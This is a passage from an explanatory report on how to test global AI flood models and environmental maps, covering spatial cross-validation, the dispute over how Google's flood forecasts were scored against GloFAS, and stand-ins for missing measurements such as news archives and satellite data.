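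Wadoux and colleagues recommend visiting a fresh random sample of places instead. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's average error, however similar neighbouring places are. Random sampling can work well for crops, where a survey team can visit randomly chosen fields. It is much less practical for floods, because a new gauge takes years to record enough floods.

Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, agree that a random sample is sound but doubt that anyone would collect one by fieldwork across the whole world. Existing global datasets are concentrated in Europe and North America, and within those regions around heavily studied sites. Random folds overestimate accuracy on such data, as the clustered samples in the Amazon experiment also showed. Meyer and Pebesma propose making the test conditions resemble the conditions of use.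 They also criticise giving a global map a single score, because it averages out the differences between continents and climates. They would grey out the areas where nobody can assess the predictions.

The two sides disagree partly because they want the score for different purposes. Wadoux and colleagues want the average accuracy of a whole map, and a test with too many remote places biases that estimate. A relief agency in the Limpopo basin needs to know the accuracy in one poorly measured region, so even an unbiased world average would be of little help to it.

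### Matching distances to the job

*kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) presents nearest-neighbour distance matching, an algorithm for making test conditions resemble the conditions of use. The algorithm first measures the distance from each place that needs a prediction to the nearest training point. If the training points aren't clustered compared with these places, random folds are enough. Otherwise, the algorithm groups the training points into geographical clusters and merges the clusters into folds. It tries up to 100 different numbers of clusters and keeps the folds whose distances between test and training points best match the distances it first measured.

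To measure the match, let G(r) be the share of places whose nearest training point lies within a distance r. The mismatch is

W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_use(r)| dr

or the area between the two curves. Suppose three villages lie 20, 60 and 100 kilometres from their nearest gauges, while random folds put three test gauges 5, 10 and 15 kilometres from theirs. With equal numbers of places, W is the average gap between the two lists in order, so it is (15 + 50 + 85) ÷ 3 = 50 kilometres. Larger folds might put the test gauges 25, 50 and 90 kilometres from the nearest training gauge, which reduces W to about 8.

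An earlier version of the method tested one point at a time. With 4,000 clustered points, the new version cut the time for choosing folds and training models from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

On an artificial map of the Iberian Peninsula, matched folds gave fairly reliable error estimates for all five sampling patterns. The mismatch W explained 60% to 73% of the variation in how far off the estimates were, depending on the score. In a second experiment, with forest biomass across Europe, W explained only 28% of the variation, and even matched folds underestimated the error when the samples were strongly clustered. Over a whole continent, geographical distance is probably a poorer stand-in for differences in climate and soil.

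Matching can also change which model a developer chooses. Meyer, Milà and colleagues predicted the number of plant species across South America from 11 predictors. The model's R² was 0.71 with random folds and 0.47 with matched folds. They used the matched folds to select five of the predictors, which raised the matched R² to 0.52. With random folds, both models had an R² of 0.71, so a developer relying on random folds would have seen no reason to prefer the simpler one.

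### When the training data miss a region

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) returned to the Amazon experiment to compare the rival methods in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*. They argue that evaluation should adapt to the prediction domain, the set of places where people will use the model. They think most real cases fall between filling small gaps among the training points and predicting an entirely new region.

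The experiment covered four sampling patterns: points scattered at random, points that missed parts of the area, points in clusters, and points confined to one region while the model had to predict another. It ran 100 times for each pattern, with random folds, spatial blocks and matched folds.

Random folds worked well for randomly scattered points but were too optimistic for the other three patterns. Spatial blocks were far too pessimistic for the scattered points, as Wadoux and colleagues had found. Matched folds gave reliable estimates for the first three patterns. All three methods were too optimistic for the fourth, in which the model had to predict a new region.

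Blocks and matched folds reproduced the long distances to the new region better than random folds did. But that region also had conditions missing from the training data, and dividing the data differently cannot add them. The estimates came closer to the truth when the researchers counted only predictions inside the area of applicability. The two methods therefore complement each other, since matched folds can estimate the error for familiar places and the index can mark where that estimate no longer holds.

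Two of the three researchers helped develop distance matching, so a test by another group would be valuable. Still, their failure case matters most for ungauged rivers. A matched test of Google's model could start from the distances between its million simulated river locations and their nearest gauges. It would probably give a useful figure for ungauged rivers in Europe, but an overly optimistic one for parts of Africa and Asia whose conditions are missing from the gauge records.

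### Weighting the test results

Distance is only one way test places can differ from the places where people use a model. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) keeps all the test results but gives more weight to those from kinds of places that are underrepresented in the test.

Suppose a test covers 90 wet basins with an average error of 2 and 10 dry basins with an average error of 5. The plain average is 2.3. If half of the basins that need forecasts are dry, the dry results should get half of the weight, which raises the estimate to 3.5. However, ten basins now determine half of the estimate. By the usual formula, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, the 100 basins provide only as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

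Brenning and Suesse apply weights for both distance and environmental conditions. In their simulations, matching distance alone removed the bias when the sampling points were clustered, but not when they favoured one kind of environment. Weighting for both stayed nearly unbiased even then. River gauges are both clustered and concentrated on certain kinds of rivers, so matching distance alone is probably not enough for them.

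The correction can also lower a model's estimated error. Brenning and Suesse used 503 monitoring stations to map nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Half of the stations stood in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is more variable and harder to predict. Weighting the results to represent the mostly rural country typically lowered the estimated error by 15% to 35%. The lower figure can't be checked directly because nobody had measured the pollution everywhere, but the uneven network is a good reason to believe it. However, the weighted estimate contained only as much information as 63 equally weighted stations would provide.

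Weighting works only if the test includes at least a few places of every relevant kind. If no gauge in the test is on a tropical river that dries up each year, there are no results from such rivers to give more weight to.

### Predicting the score itself

A developer can train a second model to predict how well the first will do, instead of measuring similarity. Nearing and colleagues tried this with Google's first global flood model. They used the F1 scores from the withheld-place test to train a random forest that predicts from a basin's attributes whether its score would be above or below the average of all gauges.

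The classifier put 73% of gauges in the correct class, and its precision and recall, pooled over the two classes, equal that same figure. Guessing would get about half right, so the attributes are informative, but the classifier was still wrong about more than one gauge in four. A similar classifier for GloFAS was right 71% of the time.

The most useful attributes for predicting the AI model's performance were basin size, elevation and two measures of evaporation that indicate dryness. No single attribute correlated strongly with the score, so a simple rule such as distrusting predictions for all basins above a certain size would work poorly. Dryness is the most consistent sign of poor performance across models. In a test of *AIFL*, another global river model, the median NSE over 2,003 basins was 0.53, and the basins that scored below the median were mostly dry or had rivers that flow for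 only part of the year.

Nearing and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether the AI model or GloFAS would do better in a given basin, but this one largely failed. It usually chose the AI model, even in 70% of the cases where GloFAS was better. An agency with access to both systems therefore can't use these attributes to decide which to trust on an ungauged river.

They then used a version of the first model that predicts the F1 score, and mapped the expected score for 2-year floods in 1.03 million watersheds. The map gives planners without a local gauge some idea of what to expect. But the model that predicts the scores was trained on gauged basins, so it has the same gaps as the flood model, and its score for a kind of basin that no gauge represents is also an extrapolation. It would make sense to calculate an area of applicability for this map too, and to grey out the watersheds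 outside it. The 73% figure may also be somewhat high for remote basins, because a test gauge with a close neighbour in the training data is easier to classify.

### How much a gauge would help

Nearing, Gauch and Rothenberg related the accuracy of Google's flood model to how much of the area upstream and downstream of a basin has gauges. They used this relationship to predict how accurate the model would be if every watershed had a gauge. They project a 20% improvement, which corresponds to an average gain of about 0.1 in NSE. Almost half of the basins that now score below 0.50 would rise above it.

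The gain is close to 0.12, the typical same-day loss when Google withheld basins from its current model, as expected if nearly every watershed is ungauged today. Both figures come from Google's models and probably rest on many of the same gauges, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

An average gain of 0.1 is small compared with the differences between kinds of rivers. Dryness affects accuracy more than gauging does, so a model may be more accurate on a wet river outside its training data than on a dry river in it. A planner therefore can't conclude that a prediction is unreliable just because the river is ungauged.

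The estimate could also help decide where to put new gauges. Meyer and Pebesma suggest collecting new samples where the dissimilarity index is high, because this enlarges the area of applicability. But gauges in those places may not improve accuracy the most. If the main problem in an unusual desert basin is poor rainfall data, for example, a gauge there might barely improve the forecasts, though it could still be worth having because it would show how well the model does there.

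### When similar attributes hide different rivers

The dissimilarity index, the weights and the skill classifiers can compare only measured attributes. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer acknowledge that if an important cause is missing from the predictors, a new region can look familiar even though the predictors relate differently to the outcome there.

Two basins can have the same rainfall, slope and soil, but in one of them farmers pump most of the dry-season flow onto their fields. If the model has no irrigation data, the dissimilarity index between the basins is zero and the irrigated one falls well inside the area of applicability, even though the model will predict water in a river that may be nearly dry.

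Dams cause a similar problem even when they are on the map, because a basin's attributes don't show when an operator will release water. Two basins with equal reservoir areas can have very different flows if one dam supplies a city and the other generates electricity at peak demand. *Hapi*'s poor scores at gauges named after dams or reservoirs suggest that this matters in practice, even in a country with good maps.

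For malaria, the attribute missing from the index may be the species of mosquito. Suppose two districts have the same temperature, rainfall and altitude, but malaria is carried by a species that breeds in puddles in the first and by one that breeds in household water tanks in the second. Cases will follow the rains in the first district and may continue through the dry season in the second. A model trained in the first could be badly wrong in the second, even though an index based on climate would rate the two as similar.

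The index also doesn't account for errors in the predictors. In a region with few rain gauges, the rainfall data may be very wrong but still fall within the normal range, so the region looks familiar. A basin's attributes may also be out of date. If an agency dammed the river last year but the attributes come from an older map, the index won't reflect the dam.

A high index is therefore more informative than a low one, because it reliably shows that the tests didn't cover a basin like this one, while a low index shows only that the measured attributes are similar. Before relying on a low index, an agency should ask people who know the basin about dams, pumping and diversions. If they report any, a developer can add them as predictors and recalculate the index, which may show that the basin is unlike any in the training data.

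## How the choice of score changes the verdict on a flood model

A planner who finds tested rivers that closely resemble her own still has to know what the testers counted as a correct warning, because the same predictions can look useful or nearly worthless depending on the rules. Google's first global flood model caught about a third of 10-year floods under the rules the company's researchers chose, but about one in seventeen when a group of hydrologists applied stricter rules to the same predictions.

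### What Google claimed in 2024

Nearing and colleagues compared Google's forecasts for up to five days ahead with same-day estimates from GloFAS, the European Union's system. They calculated an F1 score for each model at each gauge and ran a paired statistical test on the scores. These are the results for forecasts five days ahead:

| Return period | Gauges compared | Google's forecasts against GloFAS's same-day estimates | Effect size |
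|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,415 | Significantly better | 0.08 |
| 2 years | 2,162 | No significant difference | 0.0002 |
| 5 years | 1,298 | No significant difference | 0.025 |

The effect size is the difference between the two mean scores divided by their standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, so even the significant result for 1-year floods is close to a tie. The paper extends the claim to 10-year floods in a figure caption, but its text gives no test result for them.

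Nearing and colleagues had to compare Google's forecasts with same-day estimates from GloFAS, because the archive of past forecasts from the current version of GloFAS didn't yet cover a full year. A tie is a good result for Google's model, because it had to work from weather forecasts, while GloFAS's estimates came from a reanalysis made with hindsight.

In same-day estimates, Google's model had a higher F1 score than the other model at 64% of gauges for 1-year floods, 70% for 2-year floods, 60% for 5-year floods and 49% for 10-year floods. The models tied at another 27% of gauges for 10-year floods, in many cases probably because neither detected any of the few such floods on record.

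These results are all relative to GloFAS, whose own scores are low, so a forecast can be as reliable as GloFAS and still be wrong more often than right. Mean F1 for 5-year floods ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe for GloFAS, and from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific for Google's model.

The claim also doesn't cover small rivers. GloFAS's grid cells are about 5 kilometres wide, so the researchers excluded every station with a drainage area under 500 square kilometres. Google's forecast archive covers only 2014 to 2021. A gauge would record one or two 5-year floods in that time, which makes its individual F1 very crude, though the average over a thousand gauges is still informative.

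### One flood under two sets of rules

To count floods, a tester has to decide how much flow makes a flood. Nearing and colleagues used a standard US government method to estimate the flow for each return period at each gauge, once from the measured flows and once from the modelled flows. Every gauge therefore has two thresholds for each return period. A prediction counts as a hit if the measured flow crosses the measured threshold and the modelled flow crosses the modelled threshold within two days of each other.

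Take a river where the measured 10-year threshold is 500 cubic metres per second. The model tends to predict too little water here, so its own 10-year threshold is only 400. In one week the flows are:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured flow | 180 | 320 | 540 | 410 | 250 |
| Modelled flow | 150 | 240 | 330 | 430 | 290 |

The measured flow passes 500 on Wednesday and the modelled flow passes 400 on Thursday. The two crossings are one day apart, so this counts as a hit under Google's rules.

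When the measured threshold of 500 is used for both, the model issues no warning because the modelled flow peaks at 430, and the flood counts as a miss.

The forecast would also fail if the model kept its own threshold but the warning had to fall on the same day as the flood. It would then count as two errors, a miss on Wednesday and a false alarm on Thursday. A model that predicted every flood exactly one day late would have an F1 of 1 with the two-day window and 0 with same-day matching.

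### Rescoring the same predictions

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, made both changes by altering Google's evaluation code to use measured thresholds and to require floods to match on the same day. They ran it on the predictions Google had released for 5,065 basins. They scored only same-day estimates, so they did not test the five-day claim, though forecasts further ahead would normally do worse.

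Requiring same-day matches while keeping the model's own thresholds cut the median F1 for 5-year floods from about 0.42 to under 0.20. Changing only the thresholds, from the model's own to measured ones, also lowered the scores, except for 1-year floods, where the measured threshold was lower and so easier for the model to cross.

Most gauges have too few large floods to score one by one, so Li and colleagues pooled the events from all basins. In this table, "Google's rules" are separate thresholds and a two-day window, and "strict rules" are measured thresholds and same-day matching:

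| Return period | Floods missed, Google's rules | Warnings wrong, Google's rules | Floods missed, strict rules | Warnings wrong, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50 years | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 years | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

The paper calls the share of wrong warnings the "false positive rate", but it is one minus the precision. Statisticians normally use that name for the share of days without a flood on which a model issues a warning. If a model issues 12 warnings in 20 years and 11 are wrong, 92% of its warnings are wrong, but it has raised a false alarm on only about 0.15% of days. This makes the rates above 90% in the paper's abstract easy to misread.

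Only about 260 of the 5,065 basins had a 100-year flood. If each of those had exactly one, the model caught roughly 16 of them, or 6%, under the strict rules. Neighbouring basins often flood in the same storm, so there were fewer independent events than basins. The small differences between the rows for 50 and 100 years therefore mean little, but a good model could not plausibly have scored 6% through bad luck.

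The figure of 260 is surprisingly low. Nearing and colleagues' dataset averages about 27 years per basin, and the chance of at least one 100-year flood in 27 years is 1 − 0.99^27, or about 24%. At that rate, about 1,200 basins would have had one. The estimated thresholds may be too high at many gauges, which can easily happen when a method extrapolates to a 100-year flood from a few decades of data. Some of the "100-year floods" in this test may therefore be rarer than one in 100 years.

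Li and colleagues thank Google's team for commenting on a draft of the critique, but the team doesn't appear to have published a reply. The critics' tone has softened somewhat. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models*, Razavi, Li and colleagues wrote that "multiple critical flaws" inflate the model's skill, but gave no numbers. In the 2026 paper, the critics accept that modelled thresholds are legitimate for some purposes but object to using them as evidence about real flood warnings.

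### Where the extra false alarms come from

The table contains a clue about why the strict scores are so low. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of warnings per flood. Under Google's rules, there was about one warning for every 10-year flood (34 ÷ 32) and slightly less than one for every 100-year flood (14 ÷ 17). This is expected, because a model's own 100-year threshold is defined as a flow that the model rarely predicts.

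Under the strict rules there were about six warnings for every 100-year flood (6 ÷ 1, although the 1% is rounded). The model must be predicting far too much water in some basins, because a model that only underestimated floods would issue too few warnings. Dams and irrigation are likely causes, since both can keep a river's flow well below what you would expect from its rainfall.

Pooling gives such basins a lot of weight. If the modelled flow in one heavily irrigated basin crosses the measured 100-year threshold every other year, that basin adds 15 false alarms to the total over 30 years, while a typical basin adds none. The 99% may therefore reflect a minority of badly biased basins more than the typical one. Counting the false alarms in each basin would show whether this is right.

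### Measured or modelled thresholds

A model's own threshold corrects for a constant bias, since the threshold is off by the same proportion as the predictions. It can also correct for a bias that varies, as long as the model ranks the days correctly from lowest flow to highest. The model's largest floods will then fall on the right dates, and its own threshold will pick out most of them.

A warning system on an ungauged river has to work this way too, because there is no flow record from which to set a threshold from measured flows. The operator can only check whether today's modelled flow is unusually high compared with the model's past output. If a test is meant to estimate how well such warnings will do, it makes sense to score the test warnings in the same way.

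Li and colleagues reply that testers have measured thresholds at gauged basins and should use them there. They argue that if a model does badly where people can check it, nobody has grounds for trusting it elsewhere. They are right that the stricter check is possible and that Google should have reported it. But "gauged" can mislead here, because the scores that Nearing and colleagues published come from runs that withheld each test gauge from training. Li and colleagues set out to reproduce those scores before applying the stricter check. If they used the same runs, their results already show how the model does on rivers whose records were not in its training data. An operator who has a gauge could use its record to correct the model's bias before setting an alarm level, which the stricter check doesn't allow for.

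Using separate thresholds for the model and the measurements, however, hides errors in the size of a flood. A levee built to hold 500 cubic metres per second will overflow above that flow, whatever the model's threshold is. An engineer who wants to know whether the water will go over the top needs the measured threshold, and so does anyone who uses the predicted flow to map which streets will flood.

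Using separate thresholds can also make a good prediction count as an error. Li and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical floods in which the modelled and measured flows are almost the same. Suppose both flows peak at 450 in the river above. The modelled flow has crossed its threshold of 400, but the measured flow has not reached its threshold of 500, so Google's rules record a false alarm. This can happen when a model is accurate in one flood but too low in most others.

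An anonymous referee took a similar view while reviewing *Enhancing flood forecasting reliability in data-scarce regions* (Duku, 2025), a paper on a rival model. The referee wrote that measured thresholds suit a model that an agency wants to adopt as an official tool, while modelled thresholds show what the model could do after a bias correction. That division seems fair. For a village without a gauge, the scores under modelled thresholds are more relevant, provided nobody treats the predicted flow as an accurate measure of the flood's size.

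A miss in the table also doesn't always mean that people got no warning. If a 100-year flood arrives and the model predicts only a 30-year flood, the prediction is a miss at the 100-year level, but it still crosses the model's 10-year threshold, so an agency that acts on 10-year warnings would have acted. Li and colleagues anticipate this argument and answer that the size of a disaster matters for deciding whom to evacuate first, and that some response plans, including Zambia's, use a 20-year threshold. Both points are reasonable, but neither paper reports the share of 50-year floods that came with at least a 10-year warning, which would be the most useful figure for many agencies.

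### How many days is close enough?

Same-day matching heavily penalizes small timing errors in a model that predicts one average flow for each day. If a flood crosses the threshold at 11 p.m. and the model predicts 1 a.m. the next day, the prediction is only two hours late but has the wrong date. A model that is always six hours late will get the date wrong about a quarter of the time, and one that is always twelve hours late about half the time. Under the strict rules, each wrong date counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

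A one-day error in the dates may also have affected the strict scores. Duku used Google's released predictions for 470 stations in Africa and South America, states that each value is dated one day after the day it describes, and moved the values back a day before scoring them. Li and colleagues don't mention such a correction. The strict scores aren't necessarily wrong, because Google's evaluation code, which Li and colleagues adapted, may already make the correction, and Duku worked with a different set of model runs. But if the dates were off by a day, even perfect predictions would fail same-day matching. Anyone with the released code could check this by shifting the predictions one day and scoring them again.

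A two-day window is generous in a different way. Li and colleagues point out that a same-day estimate is supposed to describe the river now. An estimate that shows a flood two days late is useless as a warning but still counts as a hit. On a small, steep river, the water may have risen and fallen again by then.

Few warnings would match a flood within this window by luck, though. The window covers five days around each flood, so ten floods in 20 years would account for 50 of about 7,300 days, and a warning on a random day would have less than a 1% chance of a match. Even if all the floods and warnings fell in a three-month wet season, the chance would be under 3%. Since 32% of the model's 10-year warnings match a flood within two days, the model clearly has skill, even if its timing is often imprecise.

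No single window suits every river. A two-day error hardly matters on the lower Amazon, where high water lasts for weeks, but it may matter more than anything else in a basin of 600 square kilometres. The window could depend on how quickly each river rises. It could also treat early and late warnings differently, because people can use a warning that comes a day early but not one that comes a day late. Li and colleagues tested windows of zero and two days. Duku's comparison includes a one-day window, which would at least allow for errors around midnight.

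### Is GloFAS a strong enough rival?

Google's model still did better than GloFAS when Li and colleagues scored both with measured thresholds. The scoring rules therefore greatly affect the models' absolute scores but not their ranking.

The 2024 comparison probably treated GloFAS fairly. Several of Nearing's co-authors worked at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs GloFAS, and ECMWF staff matched the gauges to the GloFAS grid. ECMWF has since built its own global AI river model, *AIFL*, which would be a harder benchmark for Google's next version than a physical model is.

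Li and colleagues object that GloFAS was never meant to provide the best available warning for a particular town. It gives large-scale guidance, often across borders, and many agencies use it to complement a local model. Hydrologists fit local models to a river's own record and can include its dams and diversions, so these models often do better than a global one.

In *Keeping humans in the loop improves flood forecasting*, Owen describes a 2026 study that compared machine-learning models with the system used at the California Nevada River Forecast Center, a regional office of the US weather service, for lead times of 1 to 96 hours. The centre's system generally predicted flows and flood peaks better, especially at longer lead times. The machine-learning models were sometimes better at very short lead times, but their accuracy fell quickly as lead time increased. The study covers one well-measured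 region with experienced forecasters, so it provides little evidence about places without good measurements or experienced forecasters.

The critics also suggest comparing Google's model with systems that fall between global and local models, such as GEOGLOWS, which they credit with strong results in certain regions. Cohen and colleagues have since made that comparison, and both versions of Google's model had clearly higher NSE scores than GEOGLOWS. The comparison didn't cover flood warnings, however, and GEOGLOWS could still do better in some regions despite a lower worldwide average.

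Duku's comparison also favours Duku's own model, Bakaano-Hydro. The model appears to beat both Google's model and GloFAS in Africa and South America, even when it has to match the exact day and the others get more leeway. However, the evaluation covers 1982 to 2016, and Bakaano-Hydro was trained on data from 1989 onwards. As the anonymous referee pointed out in the public discussion of Duku's paper, this means Duku scored the model on its own training data for 28 of the 35 years. Measured thresholds add to the advantage, because training on a gauge's own record removes much of the bias that those thresholds penalise.

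A flood model should be compared with whatever a town would otherwise use. For a city with a good local model, a win over GloFAS is nearly irrelevant. But many ungauged rivers have no local model, and GloFAS is a realistic alternative there, so the 2024 comparison is more useful for those places than its critics acknowledge. It still doesn't show whether either system is good enough, since even under Google's own rules about two thirds of 10-year floods came without a matching warning.

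### Why a high NSE can hide missed floods

Cohen and colleagues' published evaluation of Google's current model includes the NSE and the three components of another common score, the Kling-Gupta efficiency, but no event scores. The three components are the correlation between predicted and measured flows, the ratio of their averages, and the ratio of their variability (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

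Both reviewers of Cohen and colleagues' paper objected that such scores don't measure how well a model warns of floods. Dai Yamazaki wrote that the scores do not directly evaluate peak flows, threshold crossings, false alarms or missed events. Wenzhong Li noted that emergency managers care about the height and time of the peak, and that small and medium-sized basins usually need hourly forecasts. Konold and Schulz pointed out that the 2024 paper had reported scores for floods of four return periods, and asked for those scores again. They added that a daily average can hide the peak on a small river that rises and falls within hours.

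A model can have an almost perfect NSE and still miss many floods. Suppose a model gets the timing of every rise and fall right but shrinks each departure from the average flow by a fifth. Its squared errors are then 0.2², or 4%, of the squared departures, so its NSE is 0.96. If the average flow is 50 cubic metres per second and the flood threshold is 500, the model predicts a flood of 560 as 50 + 0.8 × 510 = 458 and issues no warning. It will miss every flood between 500 and about 612, which on many rivers would be most of them.

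The same model would do very well if it were scored against its own threshold. The threshold would fall to 50 + 0.8 × 450 = 410, and the model's prediction of 458 would cross it on the right day.

This matters for Google's current model because adding GraphCast, the AI weather model, had a similar effect. Cohen and colleagues found that it raised the correlation between predicted and measured flows but made the forecasts less variable. They attribute this to the way developers train AI weather models, which is usually to minimise the squared error. When the weather is uncertain, a smoothed prediction without extremes has the lowest expected squared error. Yamazaki suggested that the higher correlation may mean the model times floods better, while the lower variability may mean it underestimates their peaks.

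If he is right, the current model could improve on its predecessor under Google's 2024 rules, which reward timing and do not penalize a consistent error in size, but gain much less under measured thresholds. This is a guess until somebody calculates the event scores. An outside team could do that under both sets of rules, because Google has made the model runs public.

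## Stand-ins for missing measurements

Scoring flood warnings under either set of rules requires a flow record, which most rivers don't have. Nobody can go back and measure last year's flood, whereas a team checking a crop map can still survey some fields. On an ungauged river, testers have to compare the predictions with something else, such as news reports, satellite images or another model's output. All of these contain errors, so a comparison is most useful when those errors have different causes from the errors in the predictions.

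### Floods in the news

Flash floods typically start within six hours of heavy rain, often far from any stream gauge. Few instruments record them, but local news media often report them. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how Google turned these reports into an archive of urban flash floods.

Google's software collects articles about flooding in 80 languages and translates them into English. Gemini, Google's large language model, then separates reports of real floods from articles about warnings or flood policy. It works out dates from phrases such as "last Tuesday" and finds the names of streets and neighbourhoods, which the software matches to areas on Google Maps. The resulting archive, Groundsource, contains 2.6 million floods in more than 150 countries since 2000. The Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), run by the United Nations and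 the European Commission, has about 10,000 entries, mostly for high-impact events.

When Google's reviewers checked a sample by hand, 60% of the events had both the right place and the right time. They judged 82% accurate enough to be useful, for example because the event was in the correct district or within a day of the flood's reported peak. At that rate, about 470,000 of the 2.6 million events are not accurate enough to use. Groundsource also includes 85% to 100% of the severe floods that GDACS recorded from 2020 to 2026. But severe floods attract the most reporters, so we can infer little from this about how many small floods are missing.

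In *Groundsource*, a conference abstract on an earlier version, Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) report about 800,000 events and an estimated precision of 75%. They acknowledge that an archive made from news over-represents recent years, populous places and places with good news coverage.

### Scoring forecasts against the news

Google used Groundsource to train an LSTM that predicts whether a flash flood is likely in the next 24 hours. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, explain that the model makes a prediction for each 20-by-20-kilometre square with more than 100 people per square kilometre. They measured its precision against Groundsource and its recall against GDACS.

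A correct flood alert counts as a false alarm if no article mentions the flood. Suppose the model issues 100 alerts in each of two countries, and 60 of each 100 are correct. Reporters cover 80% of floods in one country and 25% in the other. The measured precision is 0.48 in the first and 0.15 in the second, although the forecasts are equally good.

Zlydenko and Cohen say their precision figures are probably too low for this reason. They audited 100 alerts on each continent and found that many of the apparent false alarms were real floods, but they don't give a corrected figure. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and in Africa it amounts to about two alerts per country. An auditor also needs evidence that a flood happened, which is hardest to find where few reporters work.

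Unreported floods don't lower recall in this way, because recall is the share of floods on GDACS's list that the model predicted. But GDACS lists mostly major disasters, so the recall may not apply to ordinary flash floods. Precision and recall also shouldn't be combined into a single F1 score, since they refer to different sets of floods.

For comparison, Zlydenko and Cohen converted the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings to the same squares and 24-hour periods. The warnings had a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%, and Google's model did about as well in many of the countries that floods hit most often. The task is therefore hard even for professional forecasters with radar. But the comparison doesn't establish that the model is as good as the forecasters, because precision depends on local news coverage and the conversion may have made the American warnings look worse.

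The recall map leaves out countries with fewer than ten GDACS floods, and Zlydenko and Cohen acknowledge that they can't accurately estimate how well the model does in many African countries. *Dissecting Groundsource* (rdjarbeng, 2026), one user's analysis of the published file, found only 4.2% of the events in Africa, where more than a sixth of the world's people live. About 65% of the events date from 2020 or later. The file has no links to the original articles and no confidence scores, so an outside tester can't easily remove the doubtful events.

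Missing reports can also affect what the model learns. In the training data, a town whose floods never reach the news looks the same as a town that never floods. The model's inputs include how built-up each area is, so it could learn to predict where floods get reported rather than where they happen. As with under-reported malaria cases, the model would score higher for this in a test against the same records.

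An entry in Groundsource is therefore fairly good evidence of a flood, but a missing entry is weak evidence that none happened. The archive is also unsuitable for estimating return periods, because the number of events it records has grown with the amount of news online. It contains no flows or water depths, so a model that predicts those has to be checked another way.

### Flooded areas seen by satellite

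Satellites also cover places without reporters, but an image shows which land is under water, not how much water is flowing down the river. To test a predicted flow, researchers have to feed it into a second model that simulates how the water would spread over the terrain, then compare the result with the image.

*Validation of the open-source hydrodynamic model SFINCS on historical river floods* (Sadana, Aerts and colleagues, 2026) did this for 499 floods in 96 countries between 2000 and 2018. It fed simulated flows from GloFAS into SFINCS, a fast physical model that calculates where the water spreads. Its main score was the critical success index (CSI), the area flooded in both the simulation and the satellite map divided by the area flooded in either. If each shows 100 square kilometres of flooding and they overlap on 60, the CSI is 60 ÷ 140, or about 0.43. The F1 score for the same flood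 would be 0.60.

The mean CSI was 0.42 in basins with an upstream area of more than 1,000 square kilometres and 0.29 in basins with less than 50. The lower score in small basins is expected because the GloFAS grid is too coarse to represent them well.

These scores test a whole chain of models and data, so it is hard to tell which part caused an error. For ten floods in the United States, Sadana and colleagues replaced the GloFAS flows with measured ones, and the CSI rose from 0.39 to 0.67. For six US floods, they replaced a 30-metre elevation map with a 1-metre map, and the CSI rose from 0.37 to 0.57. Without a gauge, a tester would see only the 0.39 and couldn't tell how much of the error came from the flows. Even a perfect flow prediction may score well below 1, since the measured flows scored only 0.67.

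GloFAS floods often peak on different days from the real ones, so the researchers used its flows from ten days before to ten days after each flood. This makes the test lenient about timing, because a peak that came a week late could still produce the right flooded area.

Nobody has measured the depth of most rivers, so Sadana and colleagues calculated it from GloFAS's own 2-year flood. This can hide errors in the amount of water GloFAS predicts. If GloFAS predicts half the true flow everywhere, the simulated channel will also be too shallow, and the water may still spill over the banks at about the right time. A flood model gets the same advantage from using its own warning thresholds.

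The satellite maps have errors too. Clouds can hide a flood, and the water may drain away before the next satellite passes, so satellite archives mostly contain large, long-lasting floods. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) found that detection also depends on what covers the ground and the type of flood. Among ten floods it lists, cloud cover was 32% for the one in Myanmar and less than 9% for the others. A tester should leave cloud-covered land out of the score, because counting it as dry would turn correct flood predictions into false alarms.

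The same paper evaluates an AI flood-mapping model, Prithvi-EO-2.0, by comparing it with two other satellite products. An AI flood forecast checked against such a map is therefore being compared with the output of another model, which was itself evaluated against satellite products rather than measurements taken on the ground.

### Measuring a river's surface from space

The Surface Water and Ocean Topography (SWOT) satellite measures the height, width and slope of a river's surface. Researchers can use these measurements to estimate the river's flow without a gauge. *A First Look at River Discharge Estimation From SWOT Satellite* (Andreadis, 2025) compares the best of these estimates with measured flows at 65 gauged stretches of river. The median correlation was 0.73, with the middle half between 0.51 and 0.89. The median bias was 50%.

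SWOT is therefore better at showing when a river rises and falls than at showing how much water it carries, probably because it can't measure the riverbed. It already provides measurements of the same quality at 11,274 ungauged locations, far more than any gauge-building programme could cover. But the satellite repeats its orbit only every 21 days, so it will miss most short floods.

*Globally Applicable Discharge Reanalysis using SWOT observations* (2026) combines SWOT's water levels with daily flows from a model, GRADES-hydroDL, to fill the gaps between satellite passes. This produces a much more complete record for rivers wider than 100 metres. However, the record includes model output, so another model's flows may match it because both models make the same mistakes.

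Even the plain SWOT estimates can make a good model look mediocre. Suppose a model's correlation with the true flow is 0.90, SWOT's is 0.73, and their errors are unrelated. The correlation between the model and SWOT will then be about 0.90 × 0.73, or 0.66. A tester who has only this figure can't tell whether more of the error comes from the model or the satellite, but a third data set can sometimes separate the two.

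### Estimating errors from three data sets

Triple collocation is a method for estimating the errors of three data sets without knowing the truth. Let *T* be the true flow on each day, and let *x*, *y* and *z* be three estimates of it:

*x* = *a*₁ + *b*₁*T* + *e*₁

*y* = *a*₂ + *b*₂*T* + *e*₂

*z* = *a*₃ + *b*₃*T* + *e*₃

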